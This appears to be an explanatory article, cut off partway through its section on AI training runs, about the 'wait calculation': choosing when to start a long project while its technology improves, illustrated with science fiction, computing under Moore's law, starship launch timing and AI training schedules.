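# The wait calculation: when to start a project while the technology for it keeps improving

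## Why starting later can mean finishing sooner

The wait calculation is a method for choosing when to start a long project while the technology for it keeps improving. It involves adding the time spent waiting for better tools to the time the work takes, and choosing the starting date that makes the total shortest. Often that date is today, but when it is months or years away, a project that waits until then will finish sooner than one that starts now. The best-known version concerns starships, and writers on interstellar flight also call it the wait equation. Other versions deal with large computations and training AI models.

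The same calculation now matters to people planning defensive projects, which aim to protect people or systems from harmful uses or failures of AI. AI does a growing share of this work and gets better at it within months, so planners have reason to ask whether a project started next year with next year's models would finish before one started today with today's models.

### The overtaken traveller

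The standard illustration is A. E. van Vogt's short story "Far Centaurus", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in January 1944. Four friends set out for Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, on a 500-year journey, using a drug to sleep through most of it. Near the end, one of them switches on the radio and finds hundreds of stations broadcasting from the system ahead. As Buhlert retells the plot in *Retro Review*, people on Earth had built far faster ships and settled Alpha Centauri long before the first crew got there. The newer ships make the trip in three hours.

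The friends' ship reached its destination as planned, but they left far too early. Some 350 years into the voyage, the narrator wakes to see a huge ship on fire, which turns out to be one of the newer, faster kind. If the friends had taken the same drug on Earth and slept there for those 350 years, they could have boarded a fast ship and reached Alpha Centauri about a century and a half earlier.

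An older example is Bernhard Kellermann's 1913 German novel *The Tunnel*, in which an engineer builds a railway under the Atlantic. His crews dig for 24 years, and the first train runs two years later. *A Radium Age Take on the 'Wait Equation'* (2022), an article on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, treats the novel as an early version of the problem because by the time the trains run, aircraft cross the ocean in less than a day and nobody wants to go by tunnel.

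The tunnel fares better in Kellermann's last chapter than in the usual retelling. Allan admits that time has overtaken him, but the rivals he lists are slower than his train. Airships need 36 hours and motorboats two and a half days, while the train needs about 24 hours and charges fares ordinary people can pay. The trains are fully booked for their first three months. The equipment, however, has aged. Allan calls his drills old-fashioned and says that others have since bored through the Rocky Mountains faster than he could have done.

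The drills make a better example than the aircraft, because they raise the question that the wait calculation answers. Suppose a rival had waited ten years and then started the same tunnel with drills that dug twice as fast. The digging would have taken 12 years instead of 24, and the rival would have broken through after 22 years, two years ahead of Allan. (The novel gives no such figures; these only show how the sum goes.)

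*The Incentive Trap* (2017), an earlier Centauri Dreams article, gives much the same general explanation. The relevant time runs from now until arrival, including the wait. If ships improve enough during the wait, a ship that launches later will arrive sooner.

### Current duration, waiting time and doubling time

Every version of the calculation uses three quantities.

- The current duration (N) is how long the project would take if it started now and kept today's technology throughout. For van Vogt's crew it was 500 years.
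- The waiting time (s) is how long the planner puts off the start.
- The doubling time (h) is how long the technology takes to become twice as fast, so that the same work takes half as long.

*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) applies the same three quantities to a starship, where the current duration is the travel time at the best speed available today.

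Using a doubling time assumes that improvement is exponential and steady, meaning the technology gets faster by the same percentage every month. With a doubling time of six months, that is about 12% a month. The tools are twice as fast as today after six months, four times as fast after twelve and eight times as fast after eighteen, and the time a given task takes halves at each step.

Take an invented defensive project with a current duration of 24 months, and suppose that the AI doing the work has a doubling time of six months. This example project shows the whole effect:

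| Wait before starting (months) | Speed of the AI, compared with today | Time the work then takes (months) | Finished, counted from today (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 17.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 18 | 8 | 3 | 21 |
| 24 | 16 | 1.5 | 25.5 |

The first six months of waiting take 12 months off the work, so the project finishes six months sooner. The next six take off only six months, so the finishing date stays the same. Another six take off three, so the project finishes three months later. Each month of waiting delays the start by a month but shortens the work by less than the previous month did, because less work is left to shorten. The finishing date is earliest when one more day of waiting would save exactly one day of work, which for the example project is after about nine months.

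A short formula gives that point for any project. It also gives a critical time of about 1.44 doubling times, and a project that would take less than this with today's technology should start at once. If the doubling time is six months, the critical time is a little under nine months, so a three-month job should start now. After a six-month wait the job would take only six weeks, but it would finish seven and a half months from now instead of three.

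The wait calculation justifies waiting only until a particular date, when the project should start. People who wait past that date because better technology is still coming end up in the incentive trap, where nobody starts because everyone expects a later starter to overtake them.

### Why the question arises for defensive projects

Repairing software is probably the most straightforward kind of defensive project. Widely used programs contain flaws that attackers can use to break in. A repair team reads the code for suspicious places, triggers them to confirm they are real flaws, writes fixes and checks that the fixes break nothing else. The team then has to persuade the program's maintainers to accept the fixes and the people who run it to install them. AI can help with nearly all the steps before this persuasion.

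Rewriting old code in a safer language is a bigger job. Much of the software in operating systems and network equipment is written in C or C++, which largely leave it to the programmer to make sure that a program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Mistakes of this kind are a common source of serious flaws. A newer language such as Rust catches most of them before the program runs, so a rewrite can remove a whole class of flaws, while a repair removes only one. But there may be millions of lines to translate, and the new version has to behave like the old one, including in odd ways that other programs depend on.

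Other teams build systems to detect the attacks and failures that nobody prevented. One system might detect traces of an AI-run intrusion in a company's network. Another might read the activity logs of the company's own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and raise an alarm when an agent goes outside its instructions. The builders have to collect examples of what they want to catch, train and test a detector, and then adjust it until there are few enough false alarms for staff to handle.

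A team that waits a year to translate old code may find that AI models now do the job several times faster, whereas a bridge builder who waits a year gets roughly the same cranes and concrete and has lost a year. The team doesn't have to pay for or produce that improvement, since AI companies release new models anyway. Waiting wouldn't be worth considering for a two-week job, but a rewrite that would take two years with today's models might last through several generations of better ones.

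### What a decider has to settle

Using the calculation for a defensive project requires answering five questions. They are in this order because what to look for in the later ones depends on the earlier answers.

1. What should be as small as possible? For a starship the usual answer is the time until arrival. A defensive team may care just as much about money or about the hours of scarce experts, and then the best date moves. In the table above, starting after 12 months instead of nine delays the finish by only half a month and cuts the work from eight and a half months to six. Some aims make the calculation irrelevant. Centauri Dreams gives the example of a mission to spread life to distant planets, which could take millennia and still succeed, so that a few decades either way hardly count. The same article quotes the aerospace engineer Jeff Greason for a more practical point: it would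 be easier to produce a 20-year mission to the nearest star than to work out how to fund one that lasts 200 years. Backers lose patience, so a short working time is worth something even when it brings the end no closer.

2. How fast does AI improve at this particular work? The answer changes the advice a great deal. With a doubling time of six months, the best wait brings the example project forward by about six and a half months. With a doubling time of 12 months it gains about one month, and with 24 months it gains nothing and the team should start today. The figure also has to come from the work in question, because a model that gets quickly better at writing new code may improve more slowly at finding flaws in old code. Nor does anything guarantee a smooth curve. Heller draws an exponential line through two centuries of vehicle speeds, but he notes that the record jumps whenever a new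 technology comes in, and he does not claim that the growth will continue.

3. Which parts of the project speed up? The table assumes that all of it does. Real projects have fixed steps, which take as long with better AI as with today's, such as a regulator's approval or the installation of an update in thousands of hospitals. If six of the example project's 24 months went on fixed steps, a six-month wait would bring the finish forward by three months instead of six.

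4. Can the work change tools midway? Van Vogt's crew could not swap engines between the stars, and the basic calculation assumes that nobody can. A software team usually can. It may start with today's AI and move the unfinished part to better models as they appear, which is called upgrading midway. A start today then no longer means 24 months of work at today's speed, and much of the case for waiting rests on the belief that it does.

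5. What happens while one waits? In the starship version, nothing much: Alpha Centauri is the same place whether a probe gets there this century or next. Software flaws are different, because they stay open until somebody repairs them, and attackers can use the improving AI too. There may also be a deadline, after which the protection comes too late to be of use. Against that, a defensive project can do some good before it is complete. A repair campaign that has reached half of the vulnerable systems already protects that half, while a probe halfway to Alpha Centauri has yet to send back a single picture of the place.

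## Large computations: how long to wait for a faster computer

In December 1999, five astronomers at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory asked when a researcher with a fixed budget and a long calculation should buy a computer. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) call the waiting time "slack" and jokingly suggest spending it at the beach, but their mathematics is correct. Their version is probably the simplest form of the wait calculation.

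Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The astronomers start from a looser version of Moore's law, in which the computing power a given sum of money buys doubles every 18 months.

### From the finishing time to the best wait

The finishing time is the waiting time s plus the work. After the wait, new computers are 2^(s/h) times as fast, where h is the doubling time, so the work takes the current duration N divided by that number:

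finishing time = s + N × 2^(−s/h)

Calculus finds the best wait by setting the slope of the finishing time to zero. The slope is easier to work out after rewriting the 2 as a power of e (about 2.718). Since 2 equals e^(ln 2), the same formula becomes

finishing time = s + N × e^(−s/t_c), where t_c = h / ln 2

This t_c is the critical time. It is also the time in which computers become e times as fast. The slope with respect to s is

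1 − (N/t_c) × e^(−s/t_c)

The 1 is the month lost by waiting a month longer, and the other term is the working time which that month saves. Setting the slope to zero gives e^(−s/t_c) = t_c/N, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the best wait:

s* = t_c × ln(N/t_c)

Putting s* back into the formula turns the working time into N × (t_c/N), which is just t_c. The earliest possible finish is therefore

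t_c + t_c × ln(N/t_c) = t_c × (1 + ln(N/t_c))

With a doubling time of 18 months, t_c is 26.0 months. Gottbrath and colleagues consider a researcher who wants to take a year off. A year is the best wait for a job that would take 41.2 months on today's computer. After the year off, the researcher buys a new machine, computes for 26 months and finishes 3.25 months earlier than by starting at once. For a job that would take 100 months today, the best wait is 35 months, and the job finishes 61 months from now, more than three years sooner than if it started at once.

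For the example project the same formulas give a best wait of 8.8 months, in line with the earlier table.

Gottbrath and colleagues also reach the critical time by another route. They ask how long someone can wait and still finish no later than a person who starts today. Setting the finishing time equal to N and solving gives

N = s / (1 − 2^(−s/h))

A job of 40 months breaks even at a wait of a little over 24 months. Waiting two years therefore doesn't delay the result, though the computing afterwards takes about 16 months, not the "year" that the paper's text allows. As the wait s approaches zero, the break-even job length N approaches h/ln 2, about 26 months, and never falls below it, so no shorter job can break even on any wait. The paper presents this limit as reassuring, because without it waiting would always be worthwhile and no work would get done.

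### Why every well-timed job takes 26 months

The job that would take 41.2 months today and the job that would take 100 both take 26 months if they start at the best date. With computer speed doubling every 18 months, each month of waiting shortens the remaining working time by about one twenty-sixth. Waiting a month therefore cuts about two months from a 52-month job, which finishes sooner as a result, but only half a month from a 13-month job, which finishes later. The time saved equals the time spent waiting when the job would take 26 months, so any longer job finishes soonest if it starts once its working time has fallen to 26 months.

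For a job shorter than t_c, the formula for s* gives a negative number, which means the best starting date has already passed. A 13-month job, for example, has a best wait of minus 18 months. If it had started 18 months ago on the computer of that time, it would have taken 26 months and would finish eight months from now, whereas a job started today will finish in 13 months. Since nobody can start in the past, the best available date is today.

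The table shows how the results change with the size of the job when the doubling time is 18 months.

| Current duration (months) | Best wait (months) | Working time (months) | Finished, counted from today (months) | Months saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 26 | 29.7 | 0.3 |
| 41.2 | 12 | 26 | 37.95 | 3.25 |
| 60 | 21.7 | 26 | 47.7 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 35 | 26 | 61 | 39 |
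| 200 | 53 | 26 | 79 | 121 |

Waiting helps very long jobs so much because doubling the size of a job adds only one doubling time to its finishing date. The 200-month job finishes 18 months after the 100-month job, because the researcher waits 18 months longer and buys a machine that is twice as fast.

Waiting saves little time on moderately long jobs. The 30-month job finishes only about nine days sooner after a wait of nearly four months. A job has to be twice as long as the critical time before the best wait makes it finish even 15% sooner. The paper overstates the gain for a 40-month job. It says that a ten-month wait makes the job finish five months sooner, but its own formula gives 2.8 months.

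The small gain doesn't depend on picking the exact date. The 41.2-month job finishes within three weeks of its best date after any wait between six and 18 months. An error in the doubling time matters more. If the researcher waits a year and computers turn out to double in speed every three years instead of every 18 months, the job finishes after 44.7 months. That is 3.5 months later than if it had started at once, so the possible loss is about as large as the possible gain.

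Waiting is much safer for the 100-month job. If the researcher waits the full 35 months and the doubling time turns out to be three years, the job still finishes 14 months sooner than if it had started immediately. I would be nervous about basing a wait on the formula for any job shorter than about twice the critical time, but much less nervous for a job four times as long as the critical time.

### Two researchers who applied the rule

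*Computational Asteroseismology* (Metcalfe, 2001) describes an early use of the rule. For his doctoral research on white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, Metcalfe built a network of 64 cheap PCs to find which model of a star's interior best matched its pulsations. The search required computing a very large number of models. He reported that his calculations fell below the 26-month threshold, so he was better off than if he had first "spent a year at the beach".

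Processor speeds quadrupled in the roughly three years after he planned the machine, as an 18-month doubling time predicts, so a new machine with 16 processors could have matched his 64. He was still right to start when he did, because by then he had his results.

*Simulations* (Frenkel 2012), a Cambridge chemist's survey of the pitfalls of computer simulation, describes the problem as a race. One group starts a massive calculation at once on the most powerful computer available, while its competitors wait for a faster one. Frenkel uses a critical time of 2.17 years, which is again 26 months, and his formula for the winner's finishing time is the same as the astronomers'. A calculation that would take the first group ten years takes its competitors about five and a half, including a wait of a little over three.

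He concludes that it isn't useful to buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years. He stresses that he is counting "wall clock" time. A calculation that needs 1,000 processor-years takes only one year on 1,000 processors, so it should start now.

### What happened to the 18-month doubling

Frenkel ends by warning that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. For ordinary processors, the part that mattered to people waiting for faster machines had already failed.

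For decades, smaller transistors let manufacturers fit more of them on a chip and switch each one faster without the chip using more power. This gain in speed without extra power, known as Dennard scaling, ended around 2005, when chips that ran any faster would have become too hot to cool cheaply. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used many of them to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores speed up a calculation only if a programmer can divide it into parts that run at the same time.

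In the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law*, Ian Fisk, who helps run scientific computing at the Flatiron Institute in New York, says laboratories used to retire a machine after three years because a new one might be at least four times as fast while using the same power. Suppliers now often sell machines with five years of support.

According to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021), ordinary processors improved by 48% a year at the peak of Moore's law and by 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Over ten years, the first rate makes processors 50 times better and the second only twice as good. In IEEE Spectrum's *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018), Patterson, a prominent processor designer, said that the speed of a single program had grown by only 3% in the previous year, and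 that anyone just waiting for faster chips would "have to wait a long time".

A slower doubling raises the critical time in proportion. The next table shows what that does to the 100-month job.

| Improvement per year | Doubling time (months) | Critical time (months) | Best wait (months) | Finished, counted from today (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 18 | 26 | 35 | 61 |
| 48% | 21 | 31 | 36 | 67 |
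| 26% | 36 | 52 | 34 | 86 |
| 8% | 108 | 156 | 0 | 100 |
| 3% | 281 | 406 | 0 | 100 |

The best wait hardly changes between the first row and the third, although the time it saves falls from 39 months to 14. When computers improve more slowly, each month of waiting saves less work, but the researcher must also wait longer for a machine that is fast enough. For the 100-month job, waiting saves no time once the doubling time exceeds 69 months. If computers improve by 8% a year, waiting saves time only for calculations that would take more than 13 years.

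By those figures, Frenkel's threshold of 2.17 years was several times too low for an ordinary processor in the year he published it. The error affects his own example less, because he assumes access to the most powerful computer in existence, and such machines can also get faster by adding processors.

Chips designed for AI have kept closer to the old pace. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that their performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, which gives a doubling every 1.7 years and a critical time of about 30 months. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. A curve fitted to the slow period would have given a critical time of 17 years, and one fitted to the fast period would have given 17 months.

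### What the derivation assumes

The formula is exact only under eight assumptions, and computing already strains most of them.

1. The planner knows how much work there is, and the amount stays fixed. Neil Thompson told MIT News that the computing power used for weather prediction has grown a trillionfold. Forecasters spent it on better forecasts rather than on finishing the old ones sooner. The work can also shrink. Patterson says that rewriting a program from Python, a convenient but slow language, into C can make it 50 times as fast. At an 18-month doubling, a researcher would have to wait more than eight years for a computer that did the same. Metcalfe had less luck, since improvements to his code cut its running time by only about 10%.

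2. All of the work speeds up. A faster computer doesn't shorten the months that people spend writing a program or making sense of its results, and it may lengthen them. According to Thompson, users must constantly redesign their algorithms to take advantage of 10 or 100 times more computing power.

3. Improvement is exponential, and the planner knows the rate. A researcher who trusted an 18-month doubling, waited a year to start the 41.2-month job and then found processors improving by 8% a year would finish nine months later than by starting at once.

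4. The start locks in the technology. The astronomers' researcher buys one computer and keeps it to the end. Frenkel makes the same assumption and calls it somewhat unrealistic. Metcalfe regretted having made it nearly true: for a few hundred dollars more he could have bought circuit boards that would later have taken faster processors, and nearly tripled the machine's speed for the price of the processors alone.

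5. Only the finishing date counts. The formula treats a month of computing as no more costly than a month of waiting. Metcalfe's machine needed looking after, and in half of it a power supply failed about every two months. He advised anyone building another to budget their time as well as their money. If the deadline is fixed instead and the aim is to get as much computing done as possible before it, the best working time is again t_c, and this version applies to AI training runs.

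6. Nothing is gained before the end. The formula gives a calculation no credit for being half finished. Metcalfe's search worked by repeatedly improving on its best models so far, so even an interrupted run could have left him with a rough answer.

7. Progress does not depend on the person waiting. One astronomer at the beach makes no difference to the chip industry, but Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle in which buyers pay for the next round of improvement. Intel spent $183 billion on research and new factories in a decade. If most customers put off buying, less money would be available for the faster computers they were waiting for. Something like this happened on a small scale when progress slowed: people who had replaced their PCs every four years began to keep them for five or six, which in turn made further progress harder to finance.

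8. Nobody opposes the project. The two groups in Frenkel's race want the same answer, and neither can make the other's calculation any harder. The problem is also the same size for the group that starts three years late.

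## Starships: when to launch if speeds keep rising

A researcher who times a calculation badly loses some months. A starship crew that times its departure badly may arrive, as van Vogt's did, to find other people already living there. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out when such a crew should leave, using a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. (A light year is the distance light travels in a year.)

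In the incentive trap, voyagers stay at home for as long as ships keep improving. But Kennedy found that waiting helps only until a particular date. Anyone who leaves on that date arrives before those who leave earlier or later.

### The voyage to Barnard's Star

If Kennedy's crew left today, it could travel at 150 kilometres per second, about ten times as fast as NASA's New Horizons probe was moving when it crossed Pluto's orbit, and the voyage would take 12,000 years. He assumes that technological growth doubles the speed every 100 years. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, he points out that if the crew waited 690 years, it would make the voyage in 100 years and arrive 790 years from now.

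The crew can do slightly better by waiting 638 years, the best wait according to the formula when the doubling time is 100 years. The voyage then takes 144 years, which is the critical time, and ends in year 782. Kennedy gives nearly the same answer, a wait of about 635 years and a voyage of 145 years.

| Departure (years from now) | Length of voyage (years) | Arrival (years from now) |
|---|---|---|
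| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 500 | 375 | 875 |
| 600 | 188 | 788 |
| 638 | 144 | 782 |
| 690 | 100 | 790 |
| 800 | 47 | 847 |

A crew that leaves in year 500 arrives in year 875, and any ship that leaves in the next 340 years gets there first. A crew that leaves in year 800 has a much faster ship, and no later ship can overtake it. But it arrives after everyone who left in the previous 280 years, because it waited too long for the extra speed. Only a crew that leaves in year 638 arrives before everyone who left earlier and everyone who leaves later.

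Kennedy adds that voyagers who leave at any time other than the best date and find the planet empty will know that growth has slowed or stopped. That follows only if somebody was sure to leave at the best date. Otherwise, the planet might be empty because nobody else went. One reader of Centauri Dreams thought it prudent for each mission to assume that no other would follow.

### Rival colonisers

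*The Wait Calculation* (Kennedy 2013) applies the result to groups competing for the same planet. Only the first to arrive can count on a return on the enormous cost of the voyage. Kennedy also expects no international law to operate between the stars, so a crew could escape attack, on the way or at the destination, only by calculating its departure precisely. He told Centauri Dreams readers discussing his first paper, "Leave at the wrong time and you'll end up last in the race," a point he said most of them had missed.

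A group that leaves early to beat its rival will lose if the rival waits for the departure date that gives the earliest arrival. Unlike in most races, then, having a rival is not a reason to start early. Two groups with equally good ships should leave at the same time and will arrive together. This assumes that neither group can slow the other down before departure, and that the planet is worth just as much in year 782 as it would have been earlier.

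Bad timing is less of a risk for a civilisation that can launch several ships. Kennedy suggests it could use the different arrival dates to encourage people to go, since others would either be there to welcome them or follow soon after with newer technology.

As with the computers, small errors in the launch date usually matter little. A crew that leaves 50 years too early or too late arrives only eight to ten years behind the best-timed crew. In a race where the first to arrive takes everything, even an eight-year delay would mean losing, but nobody could know the best date that precisely, because it depends on the growth rate, and a slight change to Kennedy's rate moves the date by centuries.

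### What grows by 1.4% a year

Summaries of Kennedy's work give three different totals for the same trip: 780, 1,111 and 712 years. Part of the confusion comes from his growth rate of 1.4% a year. If speed grew at that rate, it would double every 50 years instead of every 100, and the best-timed voyage would take 72 years, half as long as the one he describes.

Kennedy's 2013 paper clears this up by applying the 1.4% to the power available to a civilisation. Speed grows with the square root of power, because a ship needs four times as much energy to go twice as fast. Power that grows by 1.4% a year doubles in 50 years and quadruples in 100, so speed doubles in 100 years, growing by about 0.7% a year. That rate gives the 145-year voyage.

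The total of 1,111 years comes from a slower starting speed. In 2013 Kennedy assumed one twenty-thousandth of the speed of light, about 15 kilometres per second, at which the voyage would take 120,000 years. The best wait is then 967 years, and the voyage still takes 144. Starting with a ship ten times slower therefore adds about 330 years of waiting but does not lengthen the voyage. If power grows by 2% a year instead of 1.4%, the wait falls to 716 years and the voyage to 100, so the crew arrives almost three centuries sooner.

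The figure of 712 years comes from Heller, who attributes it to Kennedy and describes the 1.4% as growth in speed, starting from that of New Horizons. Those inputs instead give about 606 years, or 1,111 if the 1.4% is treated as growth in power. Centauri Dreams repeated the 712 figure when it reported on Heller's work.

The mix-up also makes Heller's disagreement with Kennedy look smaller than it is. Heller compares his own estimate of growth in speed, 4.72% a year, with Kennedy's 1.4%, but the comparable figure is 0.7%. Heller's growth rate is therefore nearly seven times Kennedy's.

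### Two centuries of speed records

Heller gets his rate by comparing two vehicles. Richard Trevithick's steam locomotive of 1804 moved at about one metre per second, and in 2015 the Voyager 1 probe was leaving the solar system at about 17,000 metres per second. A 17,000-fold increase in 211 years is about 14 doublings, or one every 15 years.

Heller then supposes that a ship could reach a star in 100 years with today's technology, though no existing ship could reach any star that quickly. The ship arrives soonest if it launches after 33 years. The voyage then takes just under 22 years, so the ship arrives in year 55 instead of year 100. A voyage that would take less than about 22 years isn't worth delaying, because 22 years is the critical time when speeds double every 15 years.

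The best launch date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. At Voyager 1's speed, the 4.3-light-year trip to Alpha Centauri would take about 75,000 years.

| Growth in speed per year | Source of the rate | Best wait (years) | Voyage (years) | Arrival (years from the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Kennedy, with power growing at 1.4% | 903 | 144 | 1,047 |
| 1.0% | Kennedy, with power growing at 2% | 668 | 101 | 769 |
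| 3.2% | Voyager 1 compared with a galloping horse | 244 | 31 | 275 |
| 4.7% | Heller, Voyager 1 compared with Trevithick's locomotive | 176 | 22 | 198 |

The third row starts the record in 1804 with the speed of a horse, because a reader of Centauri Dreams objected that a horse can gallop at 45 miles an hour over a short distance, far faster than the first trains. This lengthens the doubling time from 15 years to nearly 22 and postpones the best launch by 68 years.

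Heller found that doubling or halving either the first speed or the last changes the doubling time by only about a year. But the horse was some 20 times as fast as the locomotive, a much larger difference than the factor of two he tested. He warns that small changes in a growth rate have "dramatic effects" on the predictions and that readers should accept his numbers only with reservation.

Other readers objected that he had mixed crewed vehicles with uncrewed probes. The strongest objection is that no probe launched since Voyager 1 in 1977 is leaving the solar system faster than it is. Growth of 4.72% a year would have made a probe launched in 2025 about nine times as fast as Voyager 1, and even Kennedy's 0.7% would have made it about 40% faster.

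Estimates based on energy vary widely too. According to Centauri Dreams (2010), the propulsion researcher Marc Millis compared the energy a 75-year interstellar probe would need with forecasts of how much humanity will produce. Assuming ideal propulsion, he put the earliest launch date at 2247 and the nominal date at 2463. For advanced rockets, which need much more energy, he put them at 2301 and 2566. Most of the spread comes from the range of growth rates he considered plausible.

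I think the formula is reliable enough to show that a probe launched today at Voyager's speed would almost certainly be a waste if speeds start rising again, but not to determine the best century to launch.

### The speed of light

Nothing can travel faster than light, so speed can't keep doubling. If the top speed of starships began at 4.3% of the speed of light and doubled every 15 years, it would reach 69% after 60 years and an impossible 138% after 75.

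Heller avoids this by assuming that the ship's kinetic energy grows steadily instead of its speed, quadrupling every 15 years. At low speeds this still doubles the speed, but near the speed of light the added energy raises it much less. After 60 years of this growth, ships reach 59% of the speed of light, and after 75 years, 86%.

Waiting therefore adds less speed, so the best launch comes earlier. For Alpha Centauri the change is tiny, from 33.1 years to 32.8, because the best launch speed is still well below the speed of light. The change grows with distance. For a star ten light years away, Heller's best launch speed falls from 46% to 40% of the speed of light, so the best launch comes about two years sooner.

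Heller's best launch speed for Alpha Centauri is 19.6% of the speed of light. At that speed the 4.3 light years take 22 years, and a voyage that short isn't worth delaying. (Heller uses a starting energy that is slightly too high. The correct value gives 19.3%, which changes nothing important.) The best launch speed doesn't depend on how fast ships are today. A civilisation with slower ships has to wait longer to reach 19.6%, but it should still launch at that speed.

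Some waiting still gets ships to more distant stars sooner. If ships can already reach 20% of the speed of light and keep improving at Heller's rate, a ship to Sirius, 8.6 light years away, should wait 13 years and leave at 36%. It would then arrive in year 37 instead of year 43. For 70 Ophiuchi, 16.6 light years away, waiting 25 years moves the arrival from year 83 to year 54.

These years are measured on Earth. A reader of Centauri Dreams noted that less time would pass for the crew, since clocks on a fast ship run slow. The 29-year voyage to 70 Ophiuchi would last about 24 years for them. They would also care more about how long the voyage takes than about the wait, most of which they could spend at home.

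### When progress has a ceiling

Other technologies may have much lower ceilings than the speed of light. Another reader of the same article argued that each form of transport improves quickly at first and then levels off, following an S-curve, and that chemical rockets have already levelled off.

The wait calculation can handle an S-curve. Suppose that the technology can never become more than L times as fast as today, and that its growth rate falls in proportion to the room left below that ceiling. The finishing time is then

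finishing time = s + N/L + N × (1 − 1/L) × e^(−s/t_c)

The term N/L is how long the job takes at the highest possible speed, and no amount of waiting removes it. Waiting shortens only the last term. The best wait is therefore

s* = t_c × ln(N × (1 − 1/L) / t_c)

This is the earlier formula with a smaller N, so it always gives a shorter wait. For Heller's 100-year voyage, with t_c based on a 15-year doubling, the results are:

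| Highest possible speed, compared with today | Best wait (years) | Voyage (years) | Arrival (years from now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 33 | 22 | 55 |
| 10 times | 31 | 32 | 62 |
| 4 times | 27 | 47 | 74 |
| 2 times | 18 | 72 | 90 |

The ceiling on speed reduces the benefit of waiting much more than it changes the best launch date. Waiting saves 45 years if there is no ceiling, but only ten if ships can never become more than twice as fast. A crew that didn't know about that ceiling and waited the full 33 years would arrive about four years later than it could have, but still six years sooner than if it had left at once.

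A ceiling on speed matters more for shorter jobs, because it raises the length at which waiting starts to help. If ships can only become twice as fast, a voyage has to be longer than 43 years before waiting helps, compared with 22 years without a ceiling. If AI could never become more than four times as fast as today's, the best wait for the example project would fall from 8.8 months to 6.3, and the project would finish after 21 months instead of 17.5.

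### Waiting for a breakthrough

If progress can stop, it can also jump, and several critics thought that Kennedy had ignored this. In 2006 one reader of Centauri Dreams wrote that technology was doubling every 10 to 15 years and would be doubling every two years by 2025. A crew that believed this would put off its departure for the sake of something far better. (Another reader replied that, by the same kind of reasoning, his granddaughter would be over ten feet tall before she was ten.)

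Kennedy answers that the long-run growth rate already includes breakthroughs. The rate combines progress in many connected fields, and he thinks a discovery in any one of them is unlikely to raise it suddenly. In his reply to readers, he said that innovations "are a function of the growth rate and not something apart" and that he had also done the calculation for accelerating growth.

In his own example, the voyage takes 144 years if the crew leaves at the best date. Waiting another century would get the crew there sooner only if a breakthrough cut the voyage to less than 44 years. That would require ships more than three times as fast, and ordinary growth would make them only twice as fast. If growth instead stopped for good in year 300, the crew should leave that year and would arrive in year 1800. Waiting until year 638 would delay its arrival by 338 years.

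Kennedy also argues that growth survives disasters. He finds that economic collapse, disease and changes in climate have each slowed growth only for a time, according to *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (Centauri Dreams, 2006). The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people, yet some 150 years later European ships had reached America and were trading with the Far East. Paul Gilster, who writes Centauri Dreams and trained as a medievalist, found this optimism hard to accept.

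Kennedy's example is too weak to support his argument. By his own account, Europe's population took about 250 years to recover, until 1600, which is a long interruption in a 638-year wait. Economic growth also doesn't guarantee faster spacecraft, as the decades since Voyager show. His advice against waiting for an unspecified breakthrough still seems right to me, since nobody can predict when one will come.

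Breakthrough Starshot is a plan to push probes weighing a few grams to 20% of the speed of light by shining powerful lasers on their sails. In 2017 Heller gave its nominal launch date as about 2040. His trend line doesn't reach that speed until 2191, so success would put spaceflight about 150 years ahead of the trend. A probe to Alpha Centauri should then leave at once.

No Starshot probe has flown. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Flight* (June 2025), interstellar journeys at current speeds would still take thousands of years.

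## AI training runs: the same sum with a deadline, checked against practice

Nobody has launched a starship, so the formula can't be checked against real departures. AI developers face a similar choice about when to start training a new model. In a training run, thousands of chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. Chips and training methods both improve quickly, so a developer who starts later gets more out of each month of training. Researchers know how long many past runs lasted and which chips they used, so they can compare what developers did with the timing the formula gives.

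### The most computation by a fixed date

The astronomers in Arizona fixed the amount of work and looked for the earliest finish. In *The longest training run*, a report for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) instead fixed the budget and a deadline T, and looked for the starting date S that gets the most computation done by then. They assume an AI developer buys chips on date S and runs them until T.

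Suppose that the computing speed a dollar buys grows at a yearly rate g, so that after S years it is e^(gS) times today's speed, H₀. (In this notation, growth of 1.35 times a year means g = ln 1.35, or 0.30.) The run lasts T − S years, so

computation per dollar by the deadline = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

The slope with respect to S is

H₀ × e^(gS) × [g × (T − S) − 1]

which is zero when T − S = 1/g. The best run therefore lasts 1/g years, however far away the deadline is. A developer who puts off a ten-month run by one month loses a tenth of the training time, and gains only if chips improve by more than a tenth in that month.

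This is the critical time again. If speed doubles every h, then e^(gh) = 2, so g = ln 2/h and 1/g = h/ln 2.

In the example project, the doubling time is six months and the deadline is 24 months away, so the team should start after 15.3 months and work for 8.7. It would then get through as much work as today's AI could do in 51 months, over twice what it would manage by starting now. The earlier formula, which starts from the amount of work instead of the deadline, gives the same answer. A project that would take 51 months with today's AI is best started after 15.3 months, and it finishes in month 24.

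Sevilla and colleagues illustrate their version by taking 2022 as the present and 2030 as the deadline. The computing speed a dollar bought was then doubling every 2.46 years, so g is 0.281.

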